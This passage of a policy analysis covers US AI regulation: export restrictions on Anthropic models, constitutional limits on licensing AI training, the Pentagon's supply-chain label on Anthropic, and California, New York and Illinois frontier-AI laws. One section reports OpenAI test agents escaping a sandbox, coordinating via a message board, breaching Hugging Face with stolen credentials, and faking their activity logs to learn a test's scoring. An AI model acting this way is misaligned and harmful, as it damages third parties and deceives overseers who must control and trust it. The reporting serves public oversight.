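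This is not strictly licensing, because a developer that released a model without asking would break no law until it received a letter. For a closed model the distinction matters little in practice, because the letter can arrive the same day. The greater difference from an ordinary licence is that a developer has no published standard to meet, no fixed deadline for a decision and no clear way to appeal.

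### Training, internal use and American customers

The June letter restricted two finished models. Under export law, what a developer may do with a model depends largely on the nationality of its users, as the table shows for Anthropic.

| Activity | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering Fable 5 to the public | No foreign users without a licence; Anthropic switched it off for all | No change | Allowed |
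| Offering Mythos 5 to other organisations | No foreign users without a licence; Anthropic switched it off for all | Allowed for the approved list | Allowed |
| Use by Anthropic's foreign staff | Forbidden without a licence | Allowed for Mythos 5 | Allowed for both |
| Use by Anthropic's American staff | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training new models | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The government therefore did restrict internal use, but only by foreign employees and, for Mythos 5, only for two weeks. That may have slowed research that built on the two models. It could not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from using them to develop a successor, and the licence requirement did not apply to training. Axios reports that under the August framework, employees would have limited access to a model while the government examines it. If that means the developer's employees, the framework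 would restrict internal use more broadly than the letter did, though only for 30 days, and developers would have no legal duty to comply.

The shutdown was worldwide partly because Anthropic could not tell its American customers apart from foreign ones, so it switched off both. A developer that checked identity documents could have kept serving Americans, and after June every developer has a reason to introduce such checks. If they do, the same order would work less well against a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, because Americans could still use it. R Street also notes that the order did not prevent an American from passing a model's answers to a foreigner.

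If the rivalry eased, the argument that restrictions help China overtake the United States would weaken, but so would one reason for using this power, the fear of Chinese spies that Lutnick cited. The rivalry therefore adds to both sides of the condition B > R + D. Suppose B, the value of a restriction to the government, is 7, of which 4 comes from keeping a model away from Chinese users, while R is 2 and D is 4. The government acts, because 7 exceeds 6. If the rivalry disappears, B falls to 3 and R to zero, and the government does not act, because D is still 4.

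These numbers are invented. Better relations with China would not immediately remove the government's legal power, since Russia and other countries would remain a concern and China would stay on the list of countries until officials changed the regulation. But an administration that had just announced better relations would find it more awkward to justify a shutdown by citing Chinese military intelligence. A verified agreement to limit training would expose a larger gap in export law, which gives the government no obvious way to stop an American company from training a model in the United States with American staff.

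## Constitutional limits on licensing or pausing AI development in the United States

Congress could fill that gap with a short statute requiring a federal license for any training run above a set amount of computing power. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, which easily covers a training run that costs billions of dollars and produces something sold nationwide. But other parts of the Constitution limit how Congress may use that power, and developers could sue under several of them.

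Even a weak lawsuit can make a law less effective. In the two-company example, a fine deters racing only if the expected penalty is above 3. If the expected penalty would otherwise be 5, but a developer sees an even chance that judges will strike the law down, it falls to 2.5, which is too low to deter racing. A judge can also suspend a law while a case is under way, perhaps for longer than a frontier model remains among the most advanced.

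### Whether training a model is speech

The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. In the 1990s, judges first had to decide whether that covers software, because the government required a licence to export encryption programs. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish one he had written. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that source code is expression because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The panel did not extend this to compiled programs. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules.

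In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor's challenge to the same rules, the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected but added that judges weighing the government's interest should consider what the code can do.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, because people don't exchange ideas by discussing trillions of individual numbers. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design can be expressive even though the city may regulate its lift shafts and fire exits. By this reasoning, the training statute should survive, because engineers could still publish their algorithms and would need a licence only to run them on a huge scale.

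Opponents of licensing or a pause start by arguing that the First Amendment protects what models produce. Writing for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. But in a separate opinion in that case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether this would still be true if a company left the choices to an AI.

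Lower courts have not settled whether AI outputs are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that such output is not speech. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative group, also questions whether the First Amendment covers conversations with chatbots, so opinion doesn't follow a simple left-right split. Mark and Scher take a middle position, expecting courts to protect text that a person creates with a model as that person's own speech, without giving the model any rights.

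Even if the First Amendment protects a model's output, it does not automatically protect the training. Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS* contains the claim that almost all AI regulation is illegal once output counts as speech, and a reply that most rules, including those on safety testing, regulate conduct rather than speech. The reply is closer to existing law. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. It held that the government may restrict expressive conduct if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more expression than that interest requires. A statute with a compute threshold would apply equally to a model that writes essays and one that designs proteins. It would probably pass this test if Congress could show that larger training runs bring greater dangers.

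Developers would have a good precedent for challenging a rule that applies only above a threshold of computing power. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because exemptions left only a handful of large papers paying it. Developers could argue that AI depends on computing power as newspapers depend on paper and ink, and that the threshold would burden only a handful of large companies. The government would answer that Minnesota had no good reason to single out big newspapers, whereas the biggest training runs are the most likely to produce dangerous abilities. It would need evidence for that claim, and its case would weaken if small training runs began to produce equally dangerous models.

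### Needing permission in advance

A licensing requirement also raises the problem of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

The most relevant case on publishing dangerous technical knowledge is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article. A federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and no appeals court ruled. The precedent is therefore weak, but the judge accepted that some technical information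 may be too dangerous to publish. His order also had statutory support, because the Atomic Energy Act allows such injunctions.

Mark and Scher distinguish an order that forbids publication, as in *The Progressive*, from a requirement to obtain a permit. If the government classified AI research as secret, it would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think requiring licenses for AI models would be easier to defend, even if a court ruled that models were speech, because judges allow permit systems that have procedural safeguards.

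The safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court sided with Ronald Freedman, who had shown a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The Court held that officials could require advance approval only if they decided quickly, went to court themselves to justify a ban, and got a prompt ruling from a judge. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that permits required regardless of content, such as those for events in parks, need clear standards and a route to court but not every *Freedman* safeguard.

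The training statute should fall into the more lenient category. A cautious Congress might still add a firm deadline, published criteria and fast court review. But if the statute lets a developer start training whenever the agency misses its deadline, an understaffed agency will let through runs it has not examined.

### Making developers report

A licensing agency needs information from companies, and forcing them to disclose it also raises First Amendment problems. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a service if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined terms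 like hate speech and misinformation, which the court thought forced them to give opinions on contested political subjects.

An application for a training licence would mostly contain facts, such as the amount of computing power, the security measures and the results of tests on earlier models, and the developer would submit them in confidence. A duty to publish the company's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be easier to challenge under the First Amendment, because that estimate is partly an opinion on a matter of public dispute. State disclosure laws for frontier developers can face such challenges too, according to Lawfare.

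### What a president cannot do alone

The executive branch could not create the training licence by itself. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. Licensing the training of new models in a trillion-dollar industry is surely such a matter. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law.

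A president might instead declare an emergency. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the main law on economic emergencies does not authorise tariffs, although it lets the president "regulate" imports. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies. The law would be a poor basis for requiring licences to train AI models. As Harvard Law Review notes, it covers property in which a foreigner has an interest. An American company training its own model on its own chips may not involve any such property.

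Even with a statute, an agency would have less freedom to interpret it than agencies once had. For forty years judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a law means. If Congress required a licence for "dangerous" training runs without defining the term, any developer could ask a court to define it. A numerical threshold would avoid that dispute but would soon be out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Congress can expressly authorise an agency to adjust the number if it also gives the agency a principle to follow.

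Rulemaking is also slow. An agency normally has to publish a draft rule, collect comments and answer them, which can take more than a year. Mark and Scher consider this administrative burden a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment. Congress could shorten the procedure, but a president could not.

### Property and fair procedure

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes far enough, even if the owner keeps the property. Judges consider how much value the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. A developer without a licence could still use its chips to run existing models, or rent them out, so the chips would keep much of their value. The Supreme Court has said that owners of commercial goods should expect new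 rules, even ones that make the goods worthless.

Companies would have a stronger claim to compensation for a long pause on all training, because they have committed so much money in the expectation that they could train. If the government lost such a case, it would have to pay the companies, but the pause could stay in place. Even a small chance of owing hundreds of billions of dollars could still frighten legislators, which would add to D.

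Trade secrets are also property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged the government's use and disclosure of test data it had submitted for product approval. The Supreme Court held that disclosure could be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality when the company submitted the data. The company had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the law allowed its use and disclosure. The training statute could therefore require developers to show inspectors their methods, and even allow some publication, if it stated this in advance.

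The same amendment guarantees due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government deprives someone of liberty or property. In 1981 the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to close a dangerous coal mine immediately, with a hearing afterwards. A pause order could work the same way if the danger were urgent. Mark and Scher see little risk from due process in general, but they advise Congress to state exactly when a developer becomes entitled to train. A company halfway through an approved training run has a much stronger claim to a hearing than one whose application is pending, which has little legal entitlement to lose.

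### State licences and the Colorado lawsuit

If Congress did nothing, a state might pass the training statute instead. The Supreme Court reads Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce as an implied limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders, and courts may strike down its laws if they burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state.

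In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens. Almost all the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law, ruling that a state law isn't invalid just because it changes how people do business elsewhere. California could therefore probably ban companies from selling models they had trained without a license, wherever the data center was, but a California law that directly banned training in Texas would be much harder to defend.

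Frazier thinks the pork case would not protect such a law. "A pig is a pig," he told Congress, but a model trained to satisfy one state differs from a model trained to satisfy another, so Californian rules would change the product all Americans get. He would leave frontier development to Congress in any case, because it matters to national security and the economy. But the farmers lost despite a similar complaint that they couldn't practically raise pigs for one state alone. Frazier's argument would be stronger if two states demanded incompatible training methods.

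Congress could settle the dispute over state laws by preempting them or expressly permitting them. A president can't preempt them by executive order alone, and so far the Trump administration has used lawsuits and pressed Congress to act.

The first test was of a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", such as AI systems treating job or loan applicants unfairly. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the company argued that it would have to retrain its model Grok to express the state's idea of fairness. It also complained that the law would apply to any system that affected a single Coloradan.

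Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the federal government moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law. The Justice Department made a different argument, that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law would require companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

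A federal court then paused enforcement. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes a replacement bill that dropped the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the starting date to January 2027. Colorado's politicians already had doubts about the law, so the lawsuit was not the only reason they backed away from it, but they were replacing it before the court had decided xAI's claims.

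Most of these arguments would be weak against a training licence. A compute threshold has nothing to do with race or sex, and it doesn't require a model's outputs to reflect any view of fairness. But a state that added rules about bias or political neutrality to its licence would be open to the same challenge.

### The Pentagon's label on Anthropic

Even if the training statute survived these challenges, the First Amendment would forbid an official to retaliate against Anthropic by refusing it a licence because its chief executive had criticised the president. This applies even where the official has a general power to refuse licences. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much protection the rule gives in practice.

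Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply AI to the Pentagon. The contract's terms barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply the model. Anthropic refused. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the supply chain risk label under two different laws.

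Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin of San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August. She noted in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Its remaining argument was that officials lacked "trust" in Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing beforehand. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check", though she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

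The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation, made under a broader 2018 law, by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority also held that a company could be a supply chain risk without bad intentions, and that the urgency allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic's objections after the designation.

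Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to target saboteurs, and that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.

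Refusing to sell something is not always speech, which helps explain how the two courts could disagree. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) makes this distinction but treats the officials' insults, such as "woke company", as near-admissions of their motive. A licensing agency that gave only technical reasons for a refusal would leave less evidence, so it could punish a critic with little risk of losing in court unless its criteria were specific enough for a judge to check.

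The law is still unsettled. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive.

### What Congress could authorise and what it could not

No court has ruled on a licence requirement for AI training. The table gives the most likely result for several versions of such a rule, judging by the cases above.

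| Federal rule | Could Congress authorise it? |
|---|---|
| Licence for training above a compute threshold | Probably, with clear criteria and access to a court |
| Emergency order to halt one training run | Probably, if a hearing soon follows |
| Secrecy order for AI research | Only where publication threatens immediate and grave harm |
| Publication of trade secrets submitted under a promise of confidentiality | Yes, but the government might have to pay |
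| Licence that depends on a model's political opinions | Almost certainly not |
| Refusal of a licence to punish a critic | No |

The first two rules would need a new statute to cover training inside the United States by an American company. Mark and Scher are therefore probably right that licensing can survive, although Mark (2025) presents *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as a starting point for later research. Barthold's view would endanger the statute only if judges protected AI outputs as speech and then extended that protection to the computing used to produce them. That is a real possibility because the current Supreme Court takes a broad view of free speech and is suspicious of regulators.

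### Foreign rivalry in court

Judges tend to trust the government more when it cites a foreign threat. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to its 170 million American users. The justices assumed the law affected free speech, but they deferred to Congress's judgement that China could use the app to collect Americans' data. The D.C. Circuit also said national security called for "more deference" in Anthropic's case. In April it refused to suspend the label after weighing one company's financial losses against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

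However, a foreign threat does not remove the need for a statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the troops. The Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

Rivalry could even hurt the government's defense of a training licence. If officials had spent years saying that America must stay ahead of China, a developer would quote them to argue that slowing its research endangered the country. Lin used a similar contradiction against the Pentagon, pointing out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a security risk.

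Better relations with China would therefore remove one reason for courts to defer to the government and one argument against the statute. The government could still defend the statute by citing the risk of pandemics, cyberattacks or loss of control, which exists no matter who builds the model. But it would need better evidence, because judges are less willing to accept officials' predictions about domestic safety than about foreign enemies.

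A ratified treaty limiting training would strengthen the government's legal position more than better relations with China would. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about protecting migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that Congress may pass laws to carry out a treaty even where it might otherwise lack the power. Judges would also probably regard keeping commitments to China, and getting China to keep its own, as an important government interest. But the Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement can't override the Bill of Rights, so an American developer could still challenge a licence that controlled what its models say.

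## California's vetoed and enacted frontier AI laws

California's legislature, which does not conduct foreign policy, has passed two bills on catastrophic risks from frontier models, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter one, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He signed the milder one, SB 53, exactly a year later. Rivalry with China intensified between the two decisions. DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025, and the White House published *Winning the Race* that July.

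### The two bills compared

Both bills targeted models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level only the largest training runs reach, but they differ in most other respects.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
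| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch off every copy it controls | No duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Liability | Attorney general can sue over harm or imminent danger to the public | No new liability for harm |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Safety framework | Written before training, with a redacted version published | Published and reviewed yearly |
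| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's shutdown clause, which people called a kill switch, would have left shutdowns to the developer and given no official the power to order one directly. To stop a dangerous release, the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an order. Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. But it would also have held them responsible for harm, whereas SB 53 mainly holds them responsible for publishing their plans, following them and describing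 them truthfully.

The penalties also differ in scale. A first penalty under SB 1047 could have run to billions of dollars for OpenAI if its next large training run costs as much as Scott Alexander guessed and most of the money goes on computing power. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is what OpenAI earns in about eight minutes.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's design. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence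 about how AI was developing.

Newsom's veto message does not contain the words "China" or "jobs," and it uses "innovation" once, in a warning about curtailing it. He never mentions companies leaving the state, though he points out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based there. The only race he mentions is the race to regulate. He spends most of three paragraphs criticizing the bill's design. He also disagrees with people who think California has no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and writes that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress does nothing.

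A count like this covers only the reasons a governor was willing to put in writing. Twelve days earlier, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, Newsom had said he was worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers.

The reason Newsom stressed most for vetoing SB 1047 was that it left out small models. If that had been the decisive flaw, he should have vetoed SB 53 too instead of signing it, because it has the same threshold of computing power and its revenue test exempts even more developers from most of its duties.

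### The campaign over SB 1047

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener in August 2024, OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It added that the federal government should handle legislation with such consequences for American competitiveness and national security. OpenAI thus raised the concern about foreign rivals alongside the loss of talent, which worries a state government more directly. Meta and several academics feared the bill would harm open models, because developers can't control what others do with a model once they have published it.

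Eight members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Mission Local reports that they called its underlying concerns "hypothetical". Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, opposed it separately.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk, who owned a company it would have regulated. Anthropic first asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several, including limits on when the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

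The companies' threat to leave California was weaker than it sounded, because SB 1047 would have applied to any large developer doing business in the state. A company that moved its offices to Texas would have escaped the law only by giving up its Californian customers, though the Commerce Clause might limit California's power to regulate a company based elsewhere. Newsom still had reason to take the threat seriously, because the state would have lost jobs and tax revenue.

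The opponents did not stop the bill in the legislature, where both chambers passed it comfortably. They needed to persuade only the governor.

### How the second bill passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A law can ease this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks and having officials check those disclosures, which gives legislators evidence for later laws.

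Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill. In July 2025 he added duties drawn from the experts' report, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Late amendments, listed in an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, then weakened the bill. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Instead of publishing risk assessments of models they use internally, developers would send the state a confidential summary. Some kinds of incident now counted only if they resulted in harm, a change that became important within a year.

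Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. The company said it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. Trade groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, remained opposed. The new duties were light for developers that already published detailed reports on their models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that such reports can satisfy part of the law.

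SB 53 is weaker on the "verify" half of the formula than on the "trust" half. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) says that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions" and concludes that California's political process had rejected the rest.

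### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that it might have withstood the companies' lobbying better than SB 53. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on deployment. The law still requires incident reports within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than California's, and takes effect in January 2027.

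Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that it was modelled on the laws in California and New York. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing something similar but that many of them were "captive to special interests". Like the other two laws, SB 315 requires large developers to write safety frameworks. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which SB 53 does not. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that it passed with broad support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same emphasis on published safety frameworks in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Congress could still preempt all these laws.

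OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. Their positions had changed more than their interests. Both had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring frameworks mostly obliges less careful competitors to do what the two companies already do. Matching state laws also spare developers from meeting different requirements in each state, and can serve as a draft for the single national law that both companies say they prefer. Supporting a disclosure law may also reduce demand for a stricter one.

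OpenAI's support had limits, since its president was one of the biggest donors to the super PAC network that opposed Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act.

### An attack that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents running on experimental models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet, but they found a software flaw and got out. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a message board where agents left notes for one another, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local adds that they faked parts of their activity logs.

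The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness to reach Hugging Face's servers, as Boone (2026) recounts in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the agents got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored.

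OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, when SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, and one of its officials testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Losing control of a model is reportable under SB 53 only if somebody dies or is injured. No one was hurt, so the attack probably fell below the threshold because of the late amendment that limited some categories to actual harm.

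One category might still have applied. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior. Agents that falsify their logs during a hacking test seem to fit, since the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It is debatable whether breaking into a company that shares AI models shows such a risk, and the state decided that it did not.

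Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting. The bill would have required a developer to report a model acting on its own, or a serious failure of its controls, if this increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, and a company has no reason to use a kill switch on agents it believes are contained. A yearly audit might have found the weak sandbox beforehand, but much would have depended on when the auditor came and what they were allowed to examine.

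After the attack, OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded to the incident.

In late August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes this as the first such request from a major developer. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but the request did not include a shutdown duty or liability for the damage.

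There is little sign that SB 53 has constrained anyone so far. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework required, which would violate the law. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. California had apparently announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

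### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under two older and much broader laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment it knew was flawed, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That comes close to accusing OpenAI of racing, but the company disputes it.

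A public nuisance is something that interferes with a right shared by a whole community, usually something physical such as a polluted river. Bonta contends that testing dangerous models without adequate controls is a nuisance because it endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. Californian courts have applied this law broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for the lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it knowing it was poisonous. But in 2021 a Californian judge rejected a similar claim against makers of opioid painkillers, so Bonta cannot be sure of winning.

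The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and judges have a good deal of freedom in counting violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If a judge counted each Californian who relied on OpenAI's assurances as a separate violation, the total could far exceed anything available under SB 53. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he is challenging.

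More important for racing, Bonta is asking for an order that would make OpenAI stop those practices and remove the danger. If a judge granted a strong order, OpenAI might have to suspend some tests until it had better safeguards. This would partly restore the power to halt dangerous activity that SB 1047 would have strengthened. But the order would come slowly and apply only to OpenAI. The company's spokesman objected that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own agents, though Bonta considers OpenAI's conduct part of a pattern.

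The suit has already revealed information that SB 53 did not. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta complains that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

A disclosure law can help in a case like this because it makes a company publish safety promises that an attorney general can later compare with its conduct. But the law also gives the company a reason to promise as little as possible, since a vague framework is the hardest to break, and SB 53 leaves most of the wording to the developer.

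### Which provisions survived

Three states have passed frontier AI laws, while Congress has not. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which is stricter than any AI safety law Congress has enacted. This is evidence that legislators regulate more readily when they are not responsible for competing with a foreign power.

But the strictest provisions did not become law, and rivalry with China explains little of why. Newsom vetoed a bill in September 2024 and signed one a year later, although the rivalry had intensified in between. The second bill imposed lighter duties and had the support of a leading developer. In New York, too, the legislature passed a ban on deploying dangerous models, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Both governors had to consider the industry's investment and taxes, neither of which depends on relations with China.

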